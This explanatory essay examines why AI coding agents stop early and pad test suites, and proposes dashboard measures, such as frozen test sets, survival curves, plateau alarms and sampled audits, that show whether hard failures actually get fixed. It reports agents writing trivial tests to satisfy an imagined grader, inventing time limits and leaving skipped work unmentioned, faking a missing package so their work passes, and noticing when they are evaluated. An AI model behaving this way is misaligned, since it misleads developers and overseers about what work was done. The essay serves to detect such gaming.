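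An agent might also act on a belief about who will score its work and how. OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call this reward seeking, as Fu explains. They studied a model as it trained on coding tasks, with no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly did what it thought the grader wanted, even when this went against the intent of the user or developer. Such a model would have little reason to do more than a shallow check if it believed the grader would run only a shallow one.

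Fu's agents are the most direct evidence for this explanation, because they reasoned about the likely tests before writing easy ones. Fu also mentions an agent that couldn't reproduce a reported bug because the software already contained the fix. The agent inferred that the task was probably an evaluation and looked for the existing fix instead of writing one.

Other figures that Fu collects give this explanation less support. OpenAI found that a training run focused purely on capabilities raised the rate at which a model mentioned being evaluated from 2% to 20.6% on tests of alignment. On tests of capability, which are closer to ordinary coding work, the rate stayed at zero. About 10% of the time in conversations representative of real use, GPT-5 believed that it might be under evaluation. For GPT-5.1, the figure was about 4%. A belief can influence a model that never mentions it, so these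 figures don't rule out the explanation, but they suggest it accounts for only some cases.

Cursor's experience suggests that the way people organise the work can lead agents to avoid hard tasks. If any agent can take any task, each one can leave the hard ones to the others. Greenblatt got better results after adding a planning agent that split the work into smaller tasks and created new ones for anything missing.

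Smyth and colleagues tested delegation more directly in 1,200 further runs, half requiring the main agent to use helper agents and half prohibiting it. Requiring helpers led agents to cover more of the files, but most incomplete reviews were still misleading. This supports dividing the work, but it doesn't show that agents had neglected files because no agent was responsible for them. Fu and Greenblatt also saw single agents cut work short when they had no other agent to leave it to.

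Limited context is a plausible reason for some early stopping. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 stop working when it had nearly run out of context, and Anthropic had reported similar behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6, which has a context window five times as large, left tasks badly incomplete much less often. He thinks training may have penalised long runs or cut them off at the limit, which would have made stopping early safer.

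But context limits can't fully explain this. Opus 4.6 tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), although its context window holds a million. Smyth and colleagues chose collections of files that fit within every model's context window, and agents still left files unopened in two-thirds of runs.

The evidence is mixed on whether the problem is fading. Greenblatt found that the newer of his two models did better, mostly because of its larger context window, but Fu reports that early stopping tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable. They studied different tasks, so both could be right.

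Agents sometimes write many tests because their instructions or scoring called for them, as Bob's score did in the gptme project. *agentic testing* gives the best evidence that such requests can produce tests of little value. When agents working in Rust were told to use the language's standard test framework, they wrote twice as many tests at medium reasoning effort and 25% more at a higher setting, but their programs were no more correct.

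The author also tried a popular set of written instructions that tells agents to use test-driven development. The earlier an agent read them, the more tests it wrote and the less often its program was correct. The agents chose when to read the instructions, so those that read them early may have differed in other ways.

In a quoted comment, the programmer Yossi Kreinin suggests that someone who writes tests before the code knows less about which cases will be hard. That would lead to easy tests without any wish to inflate a count. However, a request for tests doesn't explain why old failures stay unfixed, unless writing tests takes time away from repairs.

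Finally, the agent may be doing the easy work first, as a sensible developer might. None of these studies and accounts tests this explanation. To support it, a study would have to show that agents return to the hard failures once they finish the easy work, or that the failures they leave are the ones least worth fixing.

Some of what Greenblatt saw is hard to reconcile with sensible triage. His agents made up time limits as a reason to stop, and they often didn't mention skipped parts until he asked. A developer who had postponed the hard part on purpose would normally say so when handing the work over. Still, he saw this on large research and programming tasks, and an agent that leaves a hard test visibly failing has at least not hidden the failure.

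### Is it reward hacking?

Fu first thought of the behavior as reward hacking but rejected that label on closer inspection. The agents didn't rewrite tests to always pass, hardcode expected values, exit the program early to avoid a failure, or tamper with the scoring. Fu argues that they did just enough to satisfy an imagined grader, without exploiting any loophole.

On this view, the behaviour is reward seeking without reward hacking, meaning that the model tries to satisfy a grader but doesn't exploit a loophole. The reverse can also happen, when a model exploits a loophole out of habit without considering a grader.

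Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking more broadly, as achieving a high reward in a way that the system's designer wouldn't want if they understood it. The easy tests in their experiment were correct, but the designer wanted tests that represented the problem well, which the reward didn't measure.

They class the behaviour as multi-step reward hacking because it works only if the agent writes both easy tests and code that exploits them. Easy tests earn no more reward than varied ones until some code passes them, and code that always returns 0 passes only because the tests are easy.

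Fu cites this same experiment as a very clean example of early stopping, which Fu says isn't reward hacking. The two accounts describe the same behaviour but give it different names.

A more important difference is that in the DeepMind experiment, the agent's own tests decided part of its reward, so easy tests raised its score. Fu's agents used their tests to decide when to stop, and the evaluation could apply tests of its own. If the evaluation was stricter than an agent had guessed, the easy tests would have gained it nothing, and it would be odd to call that a successful exploit. The case for calling the behavior reward hacking is much stronger if the evaluation was as shallow as the agent had guessed.

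The same question applies to an agent that adds forty easy tests to a parser's suite. This is reward hacking, even on the narrower definition, if the agent's training or instructions reward a higher pass rate and its own tests count towards that rate. It is not reward hacking if nothing rewards the pass rate, so classifying the behaviour requires knowing something about how people scored or instructed the agent.

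The label a team uses for this behaviour can affect what it looks for. Fu notes that the textbook forms of reward hacking are relatively easy to catch by monitoring an agent's actions, but that such monitoring misses this behaviour. A monitor that searches for deleted tests and hardcoded answers would not flag forty correct tests of trivial inputs. Greenblatt expects the failures he describes to be harder to reduce than blatant cheating, because they are easier to miss and can look like innocent mistakes.

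## How can a dashboard show whether hard failures are being fixed?

A dashboard can track the same tests over time to show whether hard failures are being fixed. On a chosen start date, the team saves a copy of every test (the frozen test set) and records which ones fail (the baseline failures). From then on, the dashboard reports how many baseline failures are still open. It reports added tests separately, so writing new tests can't change the number of open baseline failures.

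Coding benchmarks, browser projects and bug trackers already use most of the methods below, which is evidence that the record-keeping is practical. Nobody designed these methods to catch an agent padding a test suite, so their existing use doesn't show how well they would do that.

### The same project over five weeks

Suppose an agent works for four weeks on the earlier project, which starts with 1,000 tests, 200 of them failing. All the tests the agent adds pass.

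| Week | Total tests | Passing | Pass rate | Baseline failures open | Pass rate on the frozen test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 80.0% | 200 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,020 | 85.0% | 180 | 82.0% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,330 | 88.7% | 170 | 83.0% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,830 | 91.5% | 170 | 83.0% |
| 4 | 2,600 | 2,430 | 93.5% | 170 | 83.0% |

The agent fixes nothing after week 2, but it adds 1,100 tests, which raise the pass rate by another 4.8 points. The last two columns show the plateau in fixes immediately.

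Over the four weeks, the pass rate rises by 13.5 points. The agent fixed 30 of the original 1,000 tests, which would have raised the rate from 80% to 83% if nobody had added any. So 3.0 points came from fixes and the other 10.5 from added tests:

points from fixes = 100 × baseline failures fixed / size of the frozen test set

points from added tests = total rise − points from fixes

If the agent also broke some frozen tests that used to pass, subtract those from the fixes first.

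The split between added tests and fixes depends on which you count first. If you start with the 1,600 added tests, they raise the rate from 80% to 92.3%, and the 30 fixes then add only 1.2 points. Counting the fixes first is better for a dashboard because each fix then adds 0.1 points, however many tests anyone adds.

For example, the Servo browser engine went from passing 69.9% of Web Platform Tests subtests to passing 93.4% during 2025, according to *Servo 2025 Stats* by Igalia, which maintains the engine. But in October, 188,281 more subtests passed "without any change in Servo", because the suite had gained tests for features that Servo already supported. Those subtests account for 9.4 of the 23.5 percentage points gained that year, which leaves at most 14.1 for work on the engine.

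Using the same denominator throughout doesn't solve this. Igalia divides both the January and the December counts by 1,998,146, and the denominator comes from the latest run, according to Servo's instructions for analysing its scores. A test that didn't exist in January is therefore counted as not passing that month, and it looks like progress if Servo passes it in December. A frozen test set would leave it out of both counts.

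### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

Coding benchmarks have used fixed lists of tests for years. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built 2,294 tasks from bug reports and feature requests in 12 Python projects. For each task, they ran the tests that came with the human developers' accepted solution, before and after applying that solution. A test that failed before and passed after is a fail-to-pass test.

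Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, while pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after. In WideSWE, these two groups are called target tests and regression tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that an agent solves a task only if all the tests in both groups pass. Writing its own tests therefore doesn't improve the agent's score.

In the five-week example, the 200 baseline failures correspond to fail-to-pass tests and the 800 passing tests to pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues kept only tasks where a human solution had made the failing tests pass. But a live project has no proof that its failing tests can pass, and some of them may be tests that no correct program could pass.

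Later benchmarks use the two groups to measure partial progress. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, had agents work on 100 tasks for up to 20 rounds each, trying to bring an old version of a program up to a later one. They measured how much of the gap an agent had closed:

normalised change = (passing now − passing at start) / (passing in the later version − passing at start)

In the example, if the goal is for all 1,000 frozen tests to pass, the formula gives (830 − 800)/(1,000 − 800), or 0.15. The agent has closed only 15% of the gap, although the pass rate is 93.5%. If fewer tests pass than at the start, the formula divides the loss by the number that passed at the start, so breaking all of them gives −1.

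Chen and colleagues then averaged this figure over all the rounds, with an option to give later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 over four rounds, and another scores 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The first agent has the higher plain average, 0.14 to 0.11. If each round counts twice as much as the one before, the second agent has the higher average, 0.19 to 0.15.

As the weight on later rounds increased, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. So some agents do better relative to others in early rounds than in later ones, although this doesn't show that they were avoiding hard work.

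*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, Fix Rate, for tasks that each cover a whole software release. Fix Rate is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixed, but it drops to zero if any pass-to-pass test breaks. The example project would score 15% if all 800 tests still passed and zero if one had broken. That may be reasonable for judging finished work, but on a weekly dashboard a single broken test would hide a month of repairs. The paper also suggests reporting the two groups of tests separately to diagnose problems, which suits a dashboard better.

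The normalised change has the opposite weakness, because it hides breakages. An agent that fixed 50 tests and broke 20 would also score 0.15. Totals can also hide how few tests pass in every browser. In *Improving the WPT Dashboard*, Kardell (2024) reports that of 191 tests for a graphics format, Chrome passed 166, Firefox 175 and Safari 132, but only 52 passed in every browser.

Comparing one program with itself over time carries the same risk, since the 830 frozen tests that pass in week 4 may not be the 830 that passed in week 2. The dashboard therefore needs a result for each test as well as totals. Mozilla's test runner for Firefox, for example, can compare each result with a stored expectation and report any difference as unexpected.

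### Renamed, deleted and flaky tests

It's safest to run the saved copies of the tests against the current program, because they stay the same even if an agent weakens or deletes a test in the project. But after a few months, some saved tests may call functions that no longer exist. Someone then has to update them, and the team needs rules for what still counts as the same test.

| What happens to a baseline failure | How to record it |
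|---|---|
| Someone renames or moves it | Keep the original entry, and don't count the new name as an added test |
| Someone splits it into several tests | Keep one entry, and count it as fixed only when every part passes |
| Someone deletes it | Keep it open unless a reviewer agrees that it was wrong or obsolete, then list it as withdrawn |
| Someone skips or disables it | Keep it open |
| It passes on some runs and fails on others | Count it as fixed only after several passes in a row |
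| It passes for a while, then fails again | Reopen it with its original start date |

Suppose the agent splits the parser's nested-input test into five, and the parser already passes four of them. Without the rule on splitting, the project gains four passing tests and still has one failure, just as if the agent had added four easy tests. Similarly, if someone combines ten failing tests into one, all ten entries should stay open until the combined test passes.

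Skipped tests can distort a pass rate even more. If a dashboard counts only enabled tests, an agent could raise the example project's week 4 pass rate from 93.5% to 100% by disabling the 170 tests that still fail. Servo's published rates also count only enabled tests, but Servo has a good reason to leave some out, since Igalia notes that the project doesn't yet run the whole suite.

*FIXME* (2022), a study of code comments in which developers admit to taking a shortcut, is a useful precedent for handling deleted tests. If someone deletes a whole file, the study marks the shortcuts in it as censored rather than resolved. Censored means that observation ended before anyone knew the outcome.

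That is a sensible way to treat withdrawn tests, but it assumes they are about as hard to fix as the tests that remain. An agent that deleted the tests it couldn't fix would violate that assumption, so a person should approve each withdrawal.

Browser makers have had to settle similar questions in their Interop project, which aims to make selected web features work in every major browser. As Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026) explains, the members agree on focus areas and then use the tests for those areas to track each browser through the year. Kardell argues that the counts are meaningful only because the members have a process for agreeing on the tests.

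In *Document test change proposal principles*, a discussion among project participants, one participant says that when a change to a web standard makes a test outdated, the default is to drop the test from the scores unless someone has a better solution that everyone accepts. Another proposes extra review whenever a change to a scored test worsens a browser's results.

A team using a coding agent should also check for test changes that make a baseline failure pass, because the program may be as broken as before. One participant in the Interop discussion objects that most test changes are uncontroversial and that reviewing them all would waste time. A rule that covers only 200 baseline failures would waste much less.

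Flaky tests, which pass or fail at random when nobody has changed the code, can look like fixes. If a test passes 30% of the time and the dashboard runs it once a week, it has a 76% chance of passing at least once in four weeks. The chance of five passes in a row is only 0.24%. The team should also run each test several times on the start date, so that its list of baseline failures contains only tests that fail consistently.

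Fixed tests are likely to fail again fairly often. Chen and colleagues found that most of the 20 models they tested got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a passing test. Only two, both Claude Opus models, got through more than half. The dashboard should show both fixes and reopened tests, because ten of each in a week would leave the number of open failures unchanged.

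A frozen test set eventually goes out of date. When the team replaces it, they should carry over open failures with their original dates. Otherwise, old failures would look new.

### Age, survival and backlog

The age of a failure is how long it has been open. In week 4 of the example, all 170 open failures are at least four weeks old, and they may be older because they were already failing on the start date. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) likewise couldn't observe the true ages of faults that were already present in the first version it examined. Running the tests on older versions of the code may show when each failure began.

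The average age of unresolved failures should include only baseline failures, since newly discovered bugs would lower it. Even then, the average can't show whether a failure is old because it is difficult, unimportant or forgotten.

An average fix time that covers only fixed failures can hide the ones still open. In the example, the agent fixed 20 failures in the first week and 10 in the second, for an average of about 1.3 weeks. That average is the same in week 4, and would be the same in week 40 if nothing more were fixed, because it leaves out the 170 open failures. *Underproduction* (2021), which measures how well people maintain packages in the Debian operating system, also counts open bugs, because bugs that nobody fixes are the risk it is designed to measure.

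A survival curve shows what share of the baseline failures is still open after each week. In the example, the share falls from 100% to 90%, then to 85%, and stays there. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) uses such curves for security vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel.

If the team withdraws some tests, the usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For each week, it takes the failures still on the list, works out what share of them stayed open, and multiplies these shares together:

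share still open = (1 − fixed in week 1 / open before week 1) × (1 − fixed in week 2 / open before week 2) × …

Suppose that after week 2 a reviewer withdraws 10 of the 170 open tests as invalid, and the agent then fixes 8 of the remaining 160. The estimated share of failures still open is 0.90 × 0.944 × 0.95, or about 81%. Dividing the 152 open failures by the original 200 would give 76%, because it treats the withdrawn tests as fixed. But the curve counts every failure equally, so it falls just as fast when an agent fixes only the simplest ones.

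Not all the measures that teams use to manage bug reports would help here. The backlog management index, for example, can be diluted in the same way as a pass rate. Bitergia's *Efficiency and Effectiveness Metrics to Optimize Performance* describes it as the number of issues closed in a period divided by the number submitted. If a team closes 5 issues while users submit 20, the index is 25%. If the team also files 80 trivial issues and closes them the same day, the index rises to 85%, though the original backlog is no smaller.

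TL 9000's *Problem Report Backlog Management*, part of a quality standard for the telecommunications industry, measures open problem reports as well as how promptly suppliers fix them. This is better than measuring response time alone, because quick fixes for new reports can't hide old ones that are still open.

A dashboard should always show the number of open failures beside any percentage. Kan argues in *Software Quality Metrics Overview* that customers care less about defects per thousand lines of code than about the total number of defects that might affect them. He also notes that the defect rate for a whole product improves as it ages, even if developers write new code no better than before, so he recommends measuring new code separately. A test dashboard also needs to separate new tests from old ones, though here it is the new tests that make the average look good.

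Another useful measure is the number of attempts per hard failure. The team could count an attempt whenever the agent runs the failing test, edits the relevant code and runs the test again. The plateau needs a different response if 150 of the 170 open failures have had no attempts than if each has had ten. But the count doesn't measure the quality of an attempt, and an agent could raise the count by making a trivial edit and rerunning the test.

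### Difficulty bands and weights

If the team estimates how hard each baseline failure is, the dashboard can report progress separately for easy and hard ones. Suppose the estimates and results in the example look like this:

| Estimated time to fix | Failures at start | Fixed by week 4 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 40 | 11 | 29 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 80 | 1 | 79 |
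| Over 4 hours | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The agent has fixed 15% of the baseline failures, but only one of the 140 expected to take more than an hour. A dashboard that showed only the total of 30 fixes would hide this.

OpenAI used the same kind of breakdown to check its own results on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had judged to be sound. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the selection, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was only because the selection had a larger share of easy tasks. If so, the scores within each difficulty band should have stayed about the same. They rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, so a shift towards easier tasks couldn't explain the whole increase.

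The team can also combine the bands into one number by giving harder failures more weight. If a failure counts as 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 8 hours of work, from the easiest band to the hardest, the baseline failures add up to 665 hours and the agent has fixed 12 hours' worth, or 1.8%. These weights are guesses, and counting each failure in the hardest band as 16 hours instead lowers progress to 1.0%. It is therefore better to show the bands and use the weighted figure as a supplement.

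OpenAI's estimates came from 93 software developers. For each task, three of them independently estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write a solution. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that these estimates matched the size of the eventual fixes quite well. Fixes in the shortest band changed 5 lines on average, those in the next band 14, and those in the one-to-four-hour band 50.

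The estimates are less reliable for predicting how long a fix will actually take. Brand and Denain cite a small check by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes. Four tasks are too few to settle much, but it seems wise to use such estimates to rank failures, not to set deadlines.

Estimating also takes time. If three people each spend five minutes on each of 200 failures, that is 50 hours of work. The team could save most of that time by grouping failures that give the same error message and judging one from each group.

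A cheaper method is to let several agents try each failure on a copy of the project before the real work starts, and to rate the ones that none of them fix as hard. The serious weakness of this method is that the failures rated hard will include broken tests. Brand and Denain found 85 SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved. They examined 40 of these closely and found that 14 were invalid by a strict standard.

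Whatever the method, someone other than the agent doing the work should record the difficulty estimates before the work starts. If the agent set them afterward, it could raise its weighted score by rating the failures it had already fixed as hard. Even an honest agent would tend to rate those failures too low, since a problem tends to look easier once you know the answer. Estimates made in advance will sometimes be wrong, but they can't depend on which failures the agent later fixes.

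### A plateau alarm

A plateau alarm compares the number of recent fixes with the number the team expected and alerts someone if the shortfall is too large to be chance. The expected number has to allow for a normal slowdown, because easy failures usually get fixed first. Chen and colleagues found that breakages became more common in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models in their benchmark, and they suspect that the agents had finished the easy requirements and were using trial and error on harder ones.

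In the example, the agent fixed 20 failures in week 1 and 10 in week 2. If the alarm is based on a constant rate of 10 fixes a week, the expected total for the next two weeks is 20. Only 8 fixes would set it off, because the chance of 8 or fewer would be about 0.2%. But if the weekly fixes keep halving, the expected total is 7.5 (5 in week 3 and 2.5 in week 4), so 8 fixes would be normal.

The agent in the example made none. To find out how surprising that is, you can use a Poisson model, which gives the chance of each possible count when events happen independently at a known average rate. The chance of no events when you expect m of them is e^(−m), so here it is:

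e^(−7.5) ≈ 0.00055, or about 0.06%

Under this model, two weeks without a fix is far outside a normal slowdown, so the alarm should go off. An alarm after one week would also have been reasonable, since the chance of no fixes in week 3 was e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

These figures overstate certainty because fixes to different tests often aren't independent. One mistake in a program can make many tests fail, and correcting it makes them all pass. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes an error in loading part of a program that stopped the test run from starting. After one fix, all 21 tests passed. In SWE-bench, a single solution makes 9.1 failing tests pass on average and 1,633 in the largest case, although 60% of solutions fix only one test.

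Suppose each root cause in the example makes ten tests fail. Then the 20 fixes in week 1 came from two repairs, and the 10 in week 2 came from one. The 7.5 fixes expected over the next two weeks amount to 0.75 repairs. The chance of making no repairs in that time is e^(−0.75), or 47%, so two weeks without a fix would not be surprising.

| Tests per root cause | Repairs expected in weeks 3 and 4 | Chance of none |
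|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 47% |

The alarm should therefore count the root causes fixed, where it can. Kan similarly recommends counting defects by the number of distinct causes behind the observed failures. Nobody knows the causes for certain before fixing them, but failures that share an error message or stop at the same line of code often have the same cause. Tests that started passing after the same change probably had the same cause too.

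The assumption that fixes will keep halving rests on only two weeks of data, so records from similar projects would be a better basis if the team has them. It is also pessimistic, because it implies that the agent will fix only 10 more failures after week 2, however long it works, and leave the other 160 open.

At the end of week 4, the same forecast predicts only 2.5 more fixes in total. The chance of no more fixes would then be about 8%, so an alarm with a 5% threshold could never go off again, even if the agent fixed nothing more. The team needs a second rule that doesn't depend on the forecast, such as alerting someone if the agent hasn't fixed any failure in the two hardest bands for a month. In the example, the agent fixed just one of the 140 failures in those bands, so that rule would probably catch the plateau even if all the early fixes had come from a few shared causes.

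## When fixes stop, is the agent avoiding the work, unable to do it, or facing broken tests?

When fixes stop, the agent may be avoiding failures it could fix, it may be unable to fix them, or the tests may be broken, so that a correct program fails them. The dashboard looks the same in all three cases because it only shows that the failures are still open. To tell the causes apart, a team can draw a random sample of open failures, check whether each test is valid, and give the failures with valid tests to a fresh agent one at a time.

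If fixes stop because the agent is avoiding the work, the team should change how it assigns tasks. If the agent can't do the work, the team needs a stronger model or a person. If the tests are broken, someone should correct or withdraw them.

### What each cause predicts

In the five-week example, 170 failures stay open after week 2. Here, "avoiding" a failure means that the agent could have fixed it in the time it had but didn't, for whatever reason.

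| Cause | Time spent on hard failures | Repeated attempts | Result when an agent gets one failure as its only task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Little | Few or none | Often fixes it |
| Inability | Often a lot | Several, without success | Still fails |
| Broken test | Varies | Reasonable fixes fail at the same check | Fails, or passes by making the program wrong |

A team can use the agent's transcripts to find how long it spent on a failure and how many times it tried to fix it, but this is weaker evidence than the result of assigning the agent that failure directly. An agent may stop after one attempt because it can't solve the problem, or leave a test alone because it has correctly judged the test to be broken, and both would look like avoidance in a transcript.

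Long effort also fits more than one explanation. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models on 642 tasks, one at a time. For each pairing of model and agent software, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median solved run. So agents often keep working for a long time on assigned tasks they fail, as the table predicts for inability, but they could work just as long on a task with a broken test.

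The 170 failures may well include all three kinds, so the useful question is how many there are of each.

### OpenAI's two audits

Broken tests are a serious possibility even in suites that experts have checked. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified passed a review in which three software engineers judged each of 1,699 tasks. By early 2026 the best scores were rising more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

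*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had assorted problems.

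OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation in July after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Two groups then examined those 286 separately:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
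- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed broken ones.

The groups also disagreed about what was wrong, and their categories overlapped in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests let incomplete work pass, so they can't explain why failures stay open. Without them, the two rates are much closer, at about 25% and 23%.

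Some of the remaining flaws would make any correct program fail the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test required two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, describes a test that would fail an agent for implementing "is not one of" correctly, because the test was copied from a project that had implemented it as "is one of".

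A broken task can make a capable agent look unable to do the work, and the best evidence for this comes from repairing such tasks. In one task that Dan and colleagues studied, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac, using the folder name for any application whose own name was unreadable. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No agent solved the task until the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending. After that, all five systems they tried solved it.

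Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The best agent solved 99.4% of the 642 that remained. It may have memorized some of the original fixes, which were public before the companies trained these models. Even so, few of the remaining tasks were beyond its ability.

### Why neither rate carries over to an ordinary project

The 59.4% comes from tasks that a strong model had often failed, so it is a poor guide to the rate for a whole suite. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the rate for the full benchmark would be 16.4%. Brand and Denain found many invalid tasks among the unsolved ones, but estimated the rate for the whole set at only 5% to 10%.

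*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to judge whether each task's tests would reject a reasonable correct fix. The models flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved.

The 170 open failures are also a selected group, because they remained after the agent fixed the ones it could fix easily. Broken tests are therefore probably more common among them than in the project's whole suite, but the benchmarks can't show how much more common.

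The rate also depends on what people count as broken, as these four results for the same 731 tasks show:

| Who judged the tasks | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and a researcher | Serious flaws, including tests that check too little | 27.4% |
| OpenAI's engineers | The same | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu's two models | Tests that reject some reasonable correct fix | 35% |
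| Dan and colleagues | Every task they repaired or removed, including for faults in the grading software | 66% |

Benchmarks also hide their tests from the agent. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` is unfair to an agent that can't see the test. In an ordinary project, the agent can usually open the failing test and find the name there. Many of the flaws OpenAI's audits found would therefore be minor obstacles in a project with visible tests.

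Other problems are worse in ordinary projects, where a failing test may never have passed and a single change can break many tests at once. *Introducing Automated Regression Testing in Open Source Projects* (2010) reports that in August 2007, a restructuring of the code of FreeCol, an open-source strategy game, broke its entire test suite. A team that sampled FreeCol's failures that September might have found hardly any that were caused by a fault in the game.

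### Sampling the 170 open failures

A team therefore has to measure its own backlog. The proposed procedure below borrows several steps from the benchmark audits, but it is untested as a way to diagnose plateaus.

1. Draw a random sample from the list of open baseline failures. If someone picks the tests by hand, the results won't represent the rest.
2. Check each test against the specification before any agent attempts it. Two people should judge it separately and then discuss any disagreement.
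3. Give each valid failure to a fresh agent as its only task, with a separate copy of the project and a fixed budget, such as two hours. Use the same model as before. The agent succeeds if the test passes and no other frozen test breaks, and it gets no credit for adding tests.
4. Apply the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project, run the saved tests there, and read the changes.

For the second step, consider the parser's nested-input test, which requires the position of each unclosed bracket in `[1, [2, 3], [4, [5`. Suppose the test expects positions 0, 12 and 16. If the specification requires counting characters from 1, a correct parser will report 1, 13 and 17, so the test is invalid. If the specification doesn't define the starting number, counting from 0 is an arbitrary choice, but an agent that can read the test can follow it, so the team can keep the test in the sample.

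People make mistakes in this step. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) found wrong labels in existing datasets, including tasks marked as clear even though the model couldn't open a web link that held essential information. For a disputed test, the team could copy a check that Dan and colleagues used on their repairs. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a program from the revised instructions, and they accepted the repair only if that program passed the hidden tests.

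The engineers on that project spent 404 hours carefully reviewing 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each. At that rate, a sample of 20 would take a week of work.

The fourth step guards against false successes. Dan and colleagues saw agents make a fake version of a missing software package when they couldn't download it. The agents' work passed where they had built it but failed in a clean copy.

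Suppose the team samples 20 of the 170 failures. Reviewers find 4 invalid tests, and the fresh agents solve 6 of the other 16.

| Result | Sampled tests | Share | Estimate for all 170 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid test | 4 | 20% | 34 | 14 to 71 |
| Solved when assigned | 6 | 30% | 51 | 25 to 88 |
| Still unsolved | 10 | 50% | 85 | 51 to 119 |

About 30% of the backlog, or 51 tests, was within the agent's reach. The interval around that estimate runs from roughly 15% to 52%. It comes from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927, where s is the share solved, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

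interval = (s + z²/2n ± z·√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With s = 0.3 and n = 20, this gives (0.396 ± 0.223)/1.192. The simpler textbook formula, s ± z·√(s(1 − s)/n), works badly for small samples. If the agents had solved none of the 20, that formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the team could be certain about the other 150, while Wilson's formula would give 0% to 16%.

Even at the low end of the interval, the agent could have fixed about 25 of the open failures, so inability and broken tests don't explain the whole plateau. But we can't tell from this sample whether it could have fixed a sixth of the backlog or half of it. If the team had sampled 50 failures and found the same 30%, the interval would still run from 19% to 44%.

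As with the plateau alarm, failures that share a cause make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. It's safer to group failures that seem to have the same cause, sample from the groups, and assign one test from each sampled group. The estimate then describes causes instead of tests.

### What success under assignment shows

Besides having different instructions, the fresh agents started with an empty conversation and a new budget, and they may have been luckier. Any of these three differences could explain the six successes, even if the original agent had not been avoiding the work.

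Starting with an empty conversation can make a large difference when an agent's progress has slowed. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) let single agents build programs for 8 to 12 hours, until progress had slowed. They then continued from the same code, either resuming the old session or starting a new one and clearing its conversation every three hours.

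In one case, the resumed agent spent an hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. Fresh sessions checked many more features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. The resumed agent worked the whole time, so "avoiding" describes its behaviour poorly.

The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three programs and two models, but in five of them the two approaches ended close together. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) also found that agents became less active after a few hours and that resetting the session every hour helped.

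Resets may not suit every run. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on data analysis, and resetting the code environment seemed to help runs that were going badly and hurt those that were going well. Part of that pattern could be chance, since an unusually bad run has more room to improve.

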